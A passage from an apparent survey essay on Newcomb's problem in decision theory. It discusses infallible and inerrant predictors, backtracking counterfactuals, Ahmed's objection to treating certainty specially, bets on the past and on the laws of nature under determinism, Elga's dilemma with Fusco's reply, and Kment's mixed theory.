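Fischer once thought that Nozick had suggested, but did not defend, a difference between predictors who are always right and predictors who cannot be wrong. Sobel objected that Nozick had never discussed how the two are related, and Fischer accepted the correction.

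Nozick's later position doesn't single out certainty either. By the 1990s he gave some weight to both arguments, according to Slate's career retrospective, *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). If a chooser follows his 1993 compromise and weights EDT's and CDT's scores equally, one-boxing wins whenever R is above 0.501, and by the widest margin when R is 1.

Nozick's two exceptions do suggest a respectable reason for treating a perfect record differently. A chooser who has watched a predictor succeed a million times without a single miss might start to suspect a trick, such as a hidden mechanism that empties the box when a hand reaches for both. Let q be the chooser's credence that the choice influences the contents in some such way. If it does, one-boxing gains $999,000, and if it doesn't, one-boxing loses $1,000. CDT recommends one box when

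q × $999,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000

which holds when q is greater than 0.001. So a follower of CDT who is even slightly suspicious should take one box. The reason is the suspected influence, however, and it disappears if the chooser knows for certain that there is none. The same chooser might also have more faith in an honest predictor with 99 percent accuracy than in a perfect one whose methods are a secret.

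### Always right, or unable to be wrong

"Infallible" is ambiguous, and what follows from R = 1 depends on its meaning. A man who calls a single coin toss correctly and never plays again has always been right, but he would have been wrong had the coin landed the other way. Someone who announces the result only after seeing the coin would, in that case, have announced a different result. Fischer calls a predictor inerrant if every forecast is in fact correct, and infallible if every forecast is necessarily correct. Setting R to 1 makes the chooser certain that the predictor is inerrant but leaves open whether it is infallible. Sobel's *Infallible predictors* (1988) is about predictors of this general kind.

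The two properties support different claims about what someone who chose one box and found the million would have received by taking both.

On one reading of the question, only the choice changes and the past stays as it was. The million is still in the box, so the answer is $1,001,000, and the predictor would have made a mistake. On another reading, the predictor is still right, so the past changes to fit the new choice. The box would have been empty, and the answer is $1,000. A conditional read in this second way is a backtracking counterfactual, because it implies that the past would have been different if the present act had been. People use such conditionals in everyday speech, for example when they see a high barometer reading and say that if it had been low, there would have been low pressure overnight.

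If a predictor is merely inerrant, both readings remain available, because the fact that every forecast will turn out correct does not settle what would have happened had someone chosen differently. The first reading is harder to defend when the predictor could not have been wrong, since it describes a mismatch between choice and prediction that is supposed to be impossible. Either the person could have taken both boxes, in which case the opaque box would have been empty, or they could not have taken both. It also matters whether a mistake is logically impossible or only contrary to the laws of nature, because the latter raises the problem of determinism.

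In a reply to a critic, Fischer recommends taking two boxes if the predictor is merely inerrant and one box if the predictor is infallible. He also claims that a two-boxer facing an inerrant predictor can accept the backtracking counterfactuals as true. The critic, Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, starts from the usual opinion that the solution depends on these counterfactuals. If the forecast would have been different had the chooser acted differently, one-boxing seems rational, and if not, the dominance argument for two-boxing seems to succeed. Carlson argues that Fischer fails to separate the two questions.

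Accepting backtracking conditionals creates a problem for a two-boxer who uses Stalnaker's version of the CDT formula, which relies on the probabilities of conditionals. At R = 1 on the backtracking reading, the chooser is certain that the million would be there if they took one box and would not be there if they took both. The formula then assigns $1,000,000 to one-boxing and $1,000 to two-boxing, as EDT does. To avoid this result, the two-boxer has to insist on the reading that keeps the past fixed. Lewis's formula avoids the problem because it considers only what depends causally on the choice. Fischer's combination is therefore consistent if he can explain why causal dependence matters and backtracking dependence doesn't, but he can't decide what to do using counterfactuals alone.

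Fischer's distinction is also hard for a chooser to use, because inerrant and infallible predictors have the same flawless record. If the chooser has a credence of q that this predictor could not have been wrong, and accepts Fischer's verdict in each case, one-boxing gains $999,000 with probability q and loses $1,000 otherwise. The stakes are the same as in the hidden-mechanism case, so the chooser should take one box unless they are at least 99.9 percent sure that the predictor is merely inerrant, and a million correct forecasts would hardly make anyone that sure.

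### Horgan's argument for backtracking

Terence Horgan gave the best-known defence of the backtracking reading in "Counterfactuals and Newcomb's Problem" (1981). He borrowed Lewis's idea that counterfactuals are vague. In most contexts the standard way of resolving the vagueness, which keeps the past fixed, is appropriate, but some contexts require backtracking. Horgan argued that a chooser in Newcomb's problem should use the backtracking resolution to decide between the boxes, though Lewis would not have done so.

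Horgan's argument is clearest in the limit case, where the chooser is completely certain that the forecast is correct. If the forecast is correct and they take one box, it follows logically that the million is there. If they take both, it follows that the box is empty. Horgan grants that the contents do not depend causally on the choice, but he considers this logical dependence at least as important, and thinks it clearly takes precedence when the chooser is certain. Under the standard resolution, the chooser has to consider a situation in which the predictor errs, even though they already know they are not in one.

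Horgan later restated the argument without counterfactuals. The new version relies on what he calls act-independent knowledge, which is knowledge that doesn't depend on evidence about which act the chooser will perform. Someone can know that two copies of this morning's newspaper carry the same headline before reading either, because they know how newspapers are printed. Similarly, a chooser could know that the forecast matches their act without knowing either one, because they know that a reliable process links the two.

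Horgan also set out rival arguments about what is in the chooser's power. The one-boxer says that the chooser has no power to make the forecast false. They therefore have the power to get a million by taking one box or a thousand by taking both, but not to get nothing or both sums. The two-boxer treats the contents of the box as fixed. If the million is there, the chooser has the power to take it with or without the extra thousand. If it is absent, they have the power to take a thousand or nothing. In either case, taking both boxes gets the better of the two outcomes in their power.

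Both arguments depend on whether a person can have the power to do something that they are certain not to do. Ordinarily they can; an accountant may be certain not to set fire to the office this afternoon and still be able to. So the premise that the chooser has no power to falsify the forecast is plausible if the predictor could not have been wrong, but it doesn't follow if the predictor merely won't be wrong. Horgan did not think he had shown two-boxing to be irrational. He came to regard the puzzle as a deep conflict between two principles of practical rationality.

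Horgan also extended his argument to imperfect predictors by replacing the premise that the forecast is correct with the premise that it is extremely likely to be correct. This change removes the logical guarantee, but he still thought the chooser could reasonably disregard, or heavily discount, the possibility of an error. A one-boxer who follows him therefore doesn't switch to two boxes as soon as R drops below 1.

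### Ahmed's objection to a jump at certainty

In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015), the philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that giving special weight to the predictor's infallibility is irrational, and that the temptation to do so comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion. He uses "infallible" in the weaker sense of certainly correct in actual fact.

The case for irrationality can be reconstructed as follows. Suppose someone takes both boxes when R is 0.999999 but one box when R is 1. The prizes are the same in both situations, and the choice doesn't influence the contents in either. The evidence the choice provides is also almost equally strong, since the difference is one error in a million. If the person took both boxes in the first situation because the choice has no influence, they have the same reason to do so in the second. If they took one box in the second because the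 choice is such good evidence, they have almost as strong a reason to do so in the first. Neither reason explains why so small a difference in R should change the decision.

A defender of the jump could answer that small differences sometimes do matter, as when one more vote decides an election. A made-up example, with numbers that are not Ahmed's, makes that answer harder to sustain. A predictor with an accuracy of 0.99 is equivalent to a perfect predictor with probability 0.98 and a coin-tosser with probability 0.02, because

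0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99.

Imagine that someone draws one of a hundred tickets to decide which of the two fills the opaque box, and that the draw has nothing to do with the chooser. Ninety-eight tickets name the perfect predictor. Under EDT, one-boxing is better by $999,000 against the perfect predictor and worse by $1,000 against the coin-tosser. Its overall advantage is

0.98 × $999,000 − 0.02 × $1,000 = $979,000.

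The direct calculation, (2 × 0.99 − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000, gives the same figure.

A person might take one box if the ticket named the perfect predictor, but take both without seeing the ticket because the overall accuracy is only 0.99. They would then have a 0.98 chance of giving up something they want and a 0.02 chance of gaining $1,000. If they weigh gains and losses by their probabilities, this makes sense only if they prefer one-boxing to two-boxing against the perfect predictor by less than about $20, or about 20 cents if the overall accuracy is 0.9999. But they would presumably take one box against that predictor to get a million dollars.

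The same decomposition works for any R above one half. The probability of the perfect predictor is 2R − 1, which is also the measure of a predictor's skill. A predictor with an accuracy of 0.6 is equivalent to a perfect one with probability 0.2 and a coin-tosser with probability 0.8. Someone who would take one box if the predictor were perfect, and who averages over the two possibilities, is therefore committed to taking one box at 0.6 and at any other accuracy down to 0.5005.

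The example is not a problem for CDT. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 against both the coin-tosser and the perfect predictor, so its overall advantage is 0.98 × $1,000 + 0.02 × $1,000 = $1,000. The example is a problem only for people who change their answer at certainty. They could refuse to average, on the grounds that certainty has a value of its own, but that value would have to be present at exactly 1 and absent at 0.999999. A preference for safety that grows smoothly with R would not produce such a jump.

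The illusion Ahmed has in mind is most likely the certainty effect, the tendency to give a sure outcome more weight than its probability justifies. Ahmed cites a 2008 paper on how certainty affects risk-taking. In the standard demonstration, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 80 percent of participants preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. But 65 percent preferred a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. The second pair of gambles divides each chance of winning in the first pair by four, so someone maximising expected payoff would choose the same prize both times. Many people evidently give more weight to an increase from 80 to 100 percent than to the proportionally equal increase from 20 to 25 percent.

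Tversky and Kahneman later estimated how much weight a typical person gives to each probability of a gain. On their curve, raising the chance of a prize from 0.60 to 0.61 adds about 0.006 to its weight, while raising it from 0.99 to 1 adds about 0.09. The last percentage point would therefore feel roughly fifteen times as important as the one from 0.60 to 0.61, which fits the impression that a perfect predictor is very different from a nearly perfect one.

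The certainty effect alone does not explain why someone would switch between one-boxing and two-boxing, however. If someone with these distorted weights uses the probabilities conditional on each act, and values money in proportion to its amount, one-boxing at R = 0.99 is worth about $912,000 to them and two-boxing about $56,000, so they will take one box there too. Perhaps a person who switches finds both arguments persuasive, and certainty makes the evidential one just vivid enough that they follow it. That is plausible, but experiments with ordinary gambles cannot establish it. The effect is also not universal, since in some experiments where people learned the odds by experience, certainty made the safe option less popular. The stronger part of Ahmed's thesis is the charge of irrationality, which would hold even if the psychology turned out to be wrong.

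### A lesion that is never wrong

Even if perfect accuracy doesn't justify a jump, it may still be useful for comparing cases. An argument that circulates in online forums makes the correlations in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion both perfect, so that they no longer differ in strength. Everyone with the lesion smokes and gets cancer, and nobody without it smokes or gets cancer. The conclusion drawn is that the two problems now have the same structure, so anyone who takes one box should also abstain from smoking, and anyone who smokes should take both boxes.

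When the correlation is perfect, EDT and CDT each treat the smoking case and Newcomb's problem alike. With the payoffs used earlier, where smoking gains one unit and cancer loses ten, EDT scores smoking at −9 and abstaining at 0. CDT holds the chance of cancer fixed and scores smoking one unit higher than abstaining. EDT therefore recommends abstaining and one-boxing, while CDT recommends smoking and two-boxing. Neither theory supports the popular combination of smoking and one-boxing.

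Some people object that a lesion perfectly correlated with smoking leaves no real choice. Defenders of the argument reply that the same would then be true of a perfect predictor. But this comparison works only if the lesion operates through normal deliberation, so that everyone weighs the arguments, and those with the lesion end up smoking while those without it end up abstaining. If the lesion instead makes the person's hand reach for a cigarette regardless of what they have decided, there is no decision to evaluate.

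A perfectly correlated lesion is much stranger than the one in the original story. It has to do more than produce a craving, since some people would resist a craving, perhaps after reading about EDT. Every committed follower of CDT must have the lesion, because they all smoke, and every committed follower of EDT who abstains must lack it. In effect, it influences which decision theory people find convincing. This makes it much more like the brain state that Newcomb's predictor scans, but also a poor guide to what people should do in the ordinary lesion case.

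A perfect correlation also removes evidence that made the ordinary case easy. In the ordinary case, smokers with the lesion get cancer no more often than abstainers with it, which is a good reason to believe that smoking is harmless. When the correlation is perfect, no one with the lesion abstains, so there is no such comparison to make. The chooser has to trust that smoking doesn't cause cancer, or learn it from some other kind of experiment. Anyone who feels less inclined to smoke in this version may be doubting that smoking is harmless.

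The mixture argument also applies to a chooser who has no such doubt and would smoke in the ordinary case but abstain in the perfect one. The ordinary figures, a cancer risk of 0.8 for smokers and 0.2 for abstainers, are equivalent to a 0.6 probability of a perfect lesion and a 0.4 probability of a cancer risk of one half that has nothing to do with smoking. Abstaining is better by nine units in the first situation and worse by one in the second, so EDT favors abstaining by 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 1 = 5 units, which is the difference between the earlier scores of −2 and −7. A chooser who abstains because the correlation is perfect should therefore also abstain in the ordinary case.

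The forum argument is sound, then, if a verdict can depend only on how strongly the act indicates the prior state and on whether it influences that state. But other relations may also be relevant. Nozick noted in a footnote to his 1969 essay that the explanation of what is in the opaque box mentions the chooser's act, because the predictor has a belief about it. A lesion that someone has had since birth involves no belief about what they will do. FDT makes a related distinction, since an accurate forecast can depend on the output of the chooser's decision procedure in a way that a lesion need not. In a case called XOR Blackmail, FDT gives a different verdict from EDT even though the predictor is perfect.

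## Choices fixed in advance by the past and the laws of nature

A choice can correlate perfectly with an earlier state even if nobody has predicted the choice. If determinism is true, the complete state of the world at any time, together with the laws of nature, entails its state at every other time. The state of the world a century ago and the laws then entail whether a person takes one box or two today.

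McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* describes a bet offered to a chooser who is certain of determinism. The bet pays $1 if the past and the laws of nature determine that the chooser accepts it, and costs $1 if they don't. Everyone who accepts therefore wins, but CDT doesn't always recommend accepting. Nobody can influence the past or the laws, so CDT holds fixed the chooser's credence c that they determine that the chooser accepts. Accepting then scores 2c − 1 and declining scores 0. A chooser who expects to decline has a c below one half, so CDT recommends declining.

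### Ahmed's bet on the past

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed describes a similar case in which CDT's verdict doesn't depend on c. Bob has a slip of paper with a proposition P written on it, and Alice must take one of two bets on P. Bet 1 risks $1 to win $10, and Bet 2 risks $10 to win $1. Before she chooses, Bob tells her that P is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

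| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Take Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Take Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 in each column. P is about the past, which Alice cannot affect, so the dominance argument favours Bet 1. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment attaches the same payoffs to raising an arm and not raising it, and calculates CDT scores of 11c − 1 for the act corresponding to Bet 1 and 11c − 10 for the act corresponding to Bet 2.

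Yet if Alice is certain of determinism, she can be equally certain that taking Bet 1 will lose her $1. If she takes Bet 1, the past determined that she would, so P is false. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. The expected value under EDT is therefore −1 for Bet 1 and +1 for Bet 2. Kment agrees with Ahmed that Bet 2 is the only rational choice, and compares taking Bet 1 to betting that one is not taking that very bet.

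Adding $10 to every payoff shows how close this is to Newcomb's problem. Bet 2 becomes one-boxing with $11 in the opaque box, and Bet 1 becomes two-boxing with a sure $9 in the transparent one. A two-boxer who would take Bet 2 must therefore explain how the problems differ. One possible difference is that a predictor who is always right might still have been wrong, whereas Alice could win $10 only if the past had been different or the laws had failed. McNamara thinks there are important differences between the two problems and calls CDT's support for Bet 1 absurd. But Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, finds that a closely related case meets every condition of the dominance argument for two-boxing, so anyone who accepts the argument in Newcomb's problem is under pressure to accept it there too.

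Ahmed uses the bet to support EDT. He suggests that people should think of a decision as a choice between roads that were separate all along, rather than as a fork in a single road. In Alice's case, P was always true on one road and always false on the other.

The case doesn't require certainty about determinism. On Kment's reading, P means that the past and the laws guarantee that Alice takes Bet 2, so P is false whenever they leave her choice open. Let d be Alice's credence in P, given that she takes Bet 2. Under EDT, Bet 2 scores 11d − 10 and Bet 1 scores −1, so Bet 2 is better if d exceeds 9/11, or about 0.82.

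### The bet on the laws

Ahmed's companion case concerns a proposition, L, that certain deterministic regularities are laws of nature without exceptions. The chooser is almost certain that L is true and must either endorse it or deny it. A correct statement earns $1 and an incorrect one earns nothing. The chooser cannot affect whether L is true, so endorsing it seems obviously right.

Stalnaker's version of CDT, which uses conditionals, gives a different answer, because in a deterministic world a different act would require a different past or different laws. In 1979 David Lewis proposed keeping the past the same until just before the act, when a small local violation of the actual laws, called a miracle, brings the act about.

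Suppose L is true and the chooser endorses it and wins. On Lewis's account, if they had denied L instead, a small miracle would have led to the denial. L would then have had an exception and been false, so the denial would have won too. McNamara concludes that denying L would win whenever endorsing it would. CDT therefore always permits denying L, and requires it if the chooser has any credence that L would be false whatever they did.

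Suppose the chooser's credence in L is 0.99, and they think they are equally likely to endorse or deny L whether or not it is true. Endorsing would win only if L is true and the chooser actually endorses it, which has a probability of 0.495. Denying would also win in that case, and it would win if L is false, which adds 0.01 for a total of 0.505. CDT therefore recommends betting against L, even though the chooser is 99 percent sure that L is true.

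### Keeping the laws and changing the past

The obvious repair is to hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. Cian Dorr defended this view of conditionals in 2016 with a story that McNamara retells. Frank, a philosopher of physics, has spent his career defending a law that is in fact true, and is debating a critic who thinks it has exceptions. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have had an exception and Frank's career would have rested on a mistake. That sounds plainly false. According to Dorr, the past would instead have differed microscopically, all the way back, while staying much the same at large scale.

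A causal decision theorist who adopts Dorr's account endorses L in the bet on the laws and takes Bet 2 in the bet on the past. She can also keep two-boxing in the usual Newcomb problem, because whether the box contains a million dollars is part of large-scale history. Ahmed has denied that CDT can be based on such an account, and Dorr has replied.

Kment shows that a small change to the bet on the past brings the difficulty back. The new proposition is that the laws, whatever they are, guarantee that the chooser will not raise an arm, given the universe's actual state at noon yesterday. The proposition would still refer to that state if a different act had required a different past, so only different laws could change whether it is true. A chooser who holds the laws fixed must therefore hold the proposition fixed too, and the act corresponding to Bet 1 is again $9 better in both columns,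 although it is certain to lose $1.

### Elga's dilemma

Elga calls himself a causal decision theorist but admits he has no comfortable answer to these cases. He considers two decisions in which a chooser either raises a hand or keeps it down. D is the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold, and the chooser's credence in D is above one half.

In "Betting on the laws", the chooser raises a hand to endorse D or keeps it down to deny D, and wants only to say something true. In "Newcomb on the past", the truth of H is worth a large amount M to the chooser, and keeping the hand down is worth a small amount T. H is the proposition that the world's state at the first moment of 1900, combined with D, entails that the hand goes up. Raising the hand corresponds to one-boxing, and keeping it down corresponds to two-boxing.

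A causal decision theorist will want to endorse D in the first decision and keep the hand down in the second, but neither way of supposing a different act supports both choices.

| Held fixed | Betting on the laws | Newcomb on the past |
|---|---|---|
| The past | deny D | keep the hand down |
| The laws | endorse D | raise the hand |

Ahmed had already shown that several particular versions of CDT fail to recommend both choices. Elga proves the same of every theory that scores an act by its expected value on the supposition that the chooser performs it, whatever account of supposition the theory uses. This covers EDT, Gibbard and Harper's theory, and Lewis's theory.

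The proof is a chain of inequalities. Let P₁ be the chooser's probabilities supposing the hand goes up, and P₂ the chooser's probabilities supposing it stays down.

P₁(D) ≤ P₁(H) ≤ P₂(H) ≤ P₂(not D)

The inequality on the left holds because, if the hand goes up and D is true, the state of the world in 1900 together with D must entail that it goes up, so H is true. The middle inequality comes from two-boxing, which requires that keeping the hand down be better however large M is compared with T, so supposing that the hand goes up cannot make H more probable. The inequality on the right holds because D and H together entail that the hand goes up, so if the hand stays down and H is true, D must be false.

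In "Betting on the laws", endorsing D scores P₁(D) and denying it scores P₂(not D). The chain implies that denying D scores at least as high as endorsing it. So a theory of this form that always recommends keeping the hand down in "Newcomb on the past" cannot require the chooser to endorse D.

The same chain shows why the chooser cannot hold both the past and the laws fixed. If neither supposition changed the probability of H or of D, the chain would reduce to P(D) ≤ 1 − P(D), so the chooser's credence in D could not exceed one half.

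Evidential decision theorists avoid the dilemma because they reject two-boxing anyway. A causal decision theorist might also give up two-boxing in "Newcomb on the past" by holding the laws fixed, and Elga notes that the chooser's strange preferences could make this tolerable. Few people care about the exact microscopic state of the world in 1900. This seems to be the response that gives up the least, since it keeps two-boxing when the prior state is a sum of money, but it is still vulnerable to Kment's variant of the bet on the past.

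Another option is to let what is held fixed vary with the decision. Elga considers a theory on which the chooser holds the laws fixed in "Betting on the laws" and the distant past fixed in "Newcomb on the past". McNamara also lets what is held fixed vary, because conditionals depend on context, but he wants a theory that recommends Bet 2 in Ahmed's bet on the past. In one conversation it can be natural to say that if Caesar had fought in Korea he would have used nuclear weapons, and in another that he would have used catapults. On McNamara's view, when we evaluate a conditional we must hold fixed the answer to whatever question is salient, such as whether L is a law. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, likewise blames some of the supposed problems for CDT on theories of supposition rather than on CDT itself. Elga worries that such a theory would have to specify what to hold fixed in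 every decision, including ones in which the chooser cares about both the laws and the past.

### Fusco's reply

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, responds that Elga's proof uses the same credences for both decisions, whereas a chooser's credences can change during deliberation. She imagines a predictor who applies the true laws to the initial conditions of the universe. A chooser may be confident that those laws are D but have no idea what D predicts, because nobody knows the initial conditions in enough detail. Here H is the proposition that D predicts a raised hand, and it becomes more probable as the chooser leans towards raising their hand.

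Fusco illustrates this with a resident of Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay at home or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the resident to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected them to go. If q is the resident's credence that they will go, the CDT score for going is 15q and the score for staying is 10(1 − q). At q = 0.25, going scores $3.75 and staying scores $7.50. In Brian Skyrms's 1990 model of deliberation, the chooser gradually becomes more likely to do whatever scores above the current average, so a resident who starts at q = 0.25 ends up certain of staying.

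A second version of the case has different prizes. A different predictor has put $20 in the resident's bank account if she expected them to stay, and another $5 is waiting in Secaucus in any case. Going is $5 better whatever she predicted, so the resident ends up certain of going, despite starting with the same credences as before. Fusco argues that the same can happen in Elga's decisions. Someone offered a prize for endorsing D can move towards raising a hand and become confident of H, while someone in "Newcomb on the past" moves the other way.

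Fusco differs from Skyrms on how much the starting point matters. Skyrms's resident never reaches the $15 in Secaucus, because the first small steps towards making the trip reduce the expected payoff. Fusco asks only whether an act is ratifiable, and the trip is, because it has the higher score once the resident is nearly certain of going.

Credences often shift in this way, but it is doubtful that the shift answers Elga. By Fusco's own account, keeping the hand down is better in "Newcomb on the past" whatever the chooser's credences are. So it must be better given the credences someone has at the end of deliberation in "Betting on the laws", and Elga's chain applies to those credences on their own. A chooser might then be almost certain that D and H are true and that their hand is about to go up. If they suppose that it stays down while the world in 1900 stays the same, D is false under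 that supposition, and denying D would have won. Endorsing D looks better only if they hold D fixed and let the past vary. The New Jersey example doesn't reveal this problem because its two verdicts never conflicted. Even at q = 0.25, staying is better with the original prizes and going is better with the new ones.

The same issue arises when Fusco combines Elga's decisions into one. Keeping the hand down earns $1,000, a true statement about D earns $2,000, and M still depends on H. Fusco holds that the chooser can raise the hand and end up confident that this was the better choice, because it earned $2,000 instead of $1,000. That comparison assumes that D would still have been true if the hand had stayed down. If we hold the past fixed instead, D would have been false, and the chooser would have collected both sums. Her reply therefore seems to need a reason for holding the laws fixed in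 some decisions and the past in others.

### Whether there is a decision to make

James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, argues in his 2016 review of Ahmed's book that the chooser faces no real decision if D is true, because only one of the two acts is then possible, although the chooser doesn't know which. He concludes that the chooser should compare the acts only on the assumption that D is false. Fusco has some sympathy with this view. She thinks a person who cannot raise their confidence in either act at will may not be deciding anything.

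Kment finds it far from obvious that a determined act cannot be a genuine decision, since the past might determine the act by determining that the person deliberates and decides. He also describes a bet that seems to show why deterministic possibilities should not be ignored. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing otherwise. Betting on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 otherwise. Someone who thinks determinism very probable but compares the bets only on the assumption that it is false will bet on indeterminism, risking $1,000,000 to win $1. Joyce might not apply his argument here, however. According to McNamara, Joyce has said in conversation that certainty about determinism need not prevent people from seeing themselves as free, and that the difficulty arises only in certain decision problems.

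### Kment's theory

Kment thinks causal decision theorists are wrong to focus on what an act causes. Suppose pressing a button before eight o'clock will make the world better tomorrow, but Mary is certain to press another button later with the same result. Pressing would cause the improvement, yet there is no reason to press, because the world will improve anyway. On his view, a chooser should accept all the facts that the decision doesn't causally affect and ask which act is best given those facts. They include the laws and, unless there is backward causation, the whole past.

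Under determinism, the facts that the choice doesn't affect are compatible with only one act, and the chooser doesn't know which. Kment proposes evaluating each act on the assumption that these facts allow it. In the bet on the past, this makes Bet 2 better. If the facts allow Bet 1, then P is false and Bet 1 loses $1, but if they allow Bet 2, then P is true and Bet 2 wins $1.

A rival proposal by Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson also gets this case right. For each act, they disregard any outcome that the chooser is certain the laws rule out. Kment objects with a bet that also depends on a coin tossed yesterday, which had a 0.4 chance of landing heads. P is now the proposition that the past and the laws guarantee that the chooser's arm stays down. Raising the arm wins $1 if either P is true or the coin landed heads, and keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails.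 A chooser who is certain of determinism knows that P is false if the arm goes up and true if it stays down, so raising it has a 0.4 chance of winning and keeping it down has a 0.6 chance. But either act could win or lose depending on the coin, so Sandgren and Williamson's rule excludes nothing. With the past held fixed, raising the arm scores 0.6c + 0.4 and keeping it down scores 0.6c, where c is again the credence in P, so their theory recommends raising the arm even though that act has the lower chance of winning.

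Kment's theory is a mixture of EDT and CDT:

score of A = w × (EDT score if the act is determined) + (1 − w) × (CDT score if it is not)

"Determined" here means that facts the chooser cannot causally influence settle which act they perform. The weight w is the chooser's credence that their act is determined, given that those facts allow A.

### Which Newcomb cases change

In Newcomb's problem, the theory's answer depends on what the chooser believes about determinism. The scores below assume a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time and a credence of one half that the million is in the box.

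| The chooser is certain that the act is | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| determined by unaffected facts | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| not determined by them | $500,000 | $501,000 |

A chooser who is certain that the act is determined should take one box, even though the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, while one who is certain that it is not determined should take both. If the chooser is unsure, one-boxing gains $979,000 × w and loses $1,000 × (1 − w), so it is the better choice when w exceeds about 0.001. If the chooser thinks both acts equally likely, this threshold corresponds to a credence of about 0.002 that the act is determined. Two-boxing is therefore the better choice mainly for people who are nearly certain that their choices are not determined, a condition most two-boxers would probably not welcome.

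To reach this result, Kment has to give up the dominance principle behind two-boxing, which applies whenever the states would be the same whichever act the chooser performed. Kment points out that the bet on the past already counts against this principle, because Alice would follow it by taking Bet 1 and lose. He replaces it with a restricted version that also requires each state to have the same probability whichever act is assumed to be possible. In Newcomb's problem under determinism, an act is possible only if the chooser actually performs it. The million therefore has a probability of 0.99 on the assumption that one-boxing is possible and 0.01 on the assumption that two-boxing is, so the restricted principle doesn't apply.

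An obvious worry is that the scores jump. Suppose the chooser is sure that the past gives one of the two acts a chance of 0.99, then 0.999, then 0.9999. The scores stay at $500,000 and $501,000 throughout, then change to $990,000 and $11,000 once the chooser becomes certain that the act is determined. Kment replies that the relevant credences also jump. As long as both acts are possible, assuming that one of them is possible reveals nothing about the box, but under determinism it reveals which act the chooser will perform.

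That explains the jump but may not make it seem reasonable, since a chance of 0.999999 has no more effect than a chance of one half. But the theory avoids the inconsistency in Ahmed's argument about infallible predictors. A chooser who is unsure whether the act is determined takes a weighted average of the two scores, so a slight doubt about determinism doesn't make them abandon one-boxing.

One of Kment's own cases suggests a greater drawback. A chooser must again endorse or deny L, and knows that exactly one of three blackboards carries a true message. A random device selected that blackboard, with a 60 percent chance of selecting the first, 10 percent the second and 30 percent the third. The first message says that L is true and that L and the past guarantee that the chooser will deny L. The second says that L is true and that L and the past guarantee that the chooser will endorse L. The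 third says that L is false and that the chooser has a one-in-seven chance of endorsing it.

The chooser's credence in L is 0.7, yet Kment's theory recommends denying it. If endorsing L is possible, the 60 percent message is false, and the probability that L is true is 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. If denying L is possible, the 10 percent message is false, and the probability that L is false is 0.3/0.9, or 1/3. Kment finds this recommendation plausible on reflection, because the choice doesn't affect which message is true. But among people in this position, 70 percent of those who endorse L are right and only 30 percent of those who deny it are, so his theory is open to the same complaint about poor results that one-boxers make against CDT.

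## Correlations in which the chooser causes the prediction

EDT and CDT stop disagreeing if the choice itself affects what is in the opaque box. Let c1 be the probability that the million would be there if the chooser took one box, and c2 the probability that it would be there if they took both, counting only what the choice influences. Under CDT, one-boxing scores c1 × M and two-boxing scores c2 × M + K, so CDT recommends one box when

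c1 − c2 > K/M

EDT's condition has the same form but uses ordinary conditional probabilities. In the standard problem c1 equals c2, so CDT's condition fails. If the whole correlation comes from the choice's influence on the box, c1 − c2 equals the predictor's skill and the two theories agree. A small influence is enough to meet CDT's condition. For a predictor with R = 0.9, if only a hundredth of the skill comes from this influence, c1 − c2 is 0.008, eight times the threshold with the usual prizes.

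Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, describe a game in which the choice obviously affects the payoff. Box A contains a million dollars. The player may take only that, or first take $1,000 from box B, but lifting B's lid has a 99 percent chance of opening a trap door through which the million disappears. The expected value of leaving B alone is $1,000,000, and that of lifting the lid is $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. Viger and colleagues suspect that few two-boxers would lift the lid, and think Newcomb's problem resembles this game more than two-boxers admit. But leaving the lid alone guarantees the million, whereas a Newcomb chooser who leaves the $1,000 gets nothing if the other box is already empty.

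### Mackie's survey

In "Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation" (1977), the philosopher J. L. Mackie surveyed the ways a predictor could be so reliable. Neal quotes his conclusion that "no conceivable kind of situation" satisfies everything people naturally take the story to mean.

Newcomb's problem has four conditions: the forecast is almost always right, nobody changes the box's contents after the forecast, the choice does not influence those contents, and the chooser can still decide either way. A predictor who cheats by adjusting the box after the choice violates the second condition. Backward causation violates the third. If the predictor reads the chooser's character, and that character determines the choice, the fourth is in doubt. According to Neal, Mackie considered it idle to ask what such a chooser should do, though Mackie softened this for cases where character does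 not rigidly determine the choice. A predictor who has merely been lucky would satisfy all four conditions, but past luck gives no reason to expect another correct forecast, and Viger and colleagues agree with the two-boxers about this case.

Mackie's conclusion depends on his having considered every possibility, and José Luis Bermúdez, who also doubts that anyone ever faces a real Newcomb problem, was not convinced that he had. Neal thinks that ordinary statistical patterns could make a predictor accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree, and that only near-perfect accuracy requires something fantastic. Mackie's verdict is therefore most plausible when the predictor is almost never wrong, and a chooser who meets such a predictor has reason to wonder which part of the description is false.

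### Cheating and backward causation

Cheating is the most ordinary explanation. A conjuror who sees the choice and then slips the money in or out will have a perfect record, and both theories recommend taking one box against him because the choice comes first. A witness who inspected the box beforehand and kept watching it could expose the trick. In a footnote, Neal mentions a 2004 discussion by McKay, who asked whether a chooser facing a perfect predictor should conclude that their act influences the past. McKay decided that backward causation raised too many new problems and considered cheating instead.

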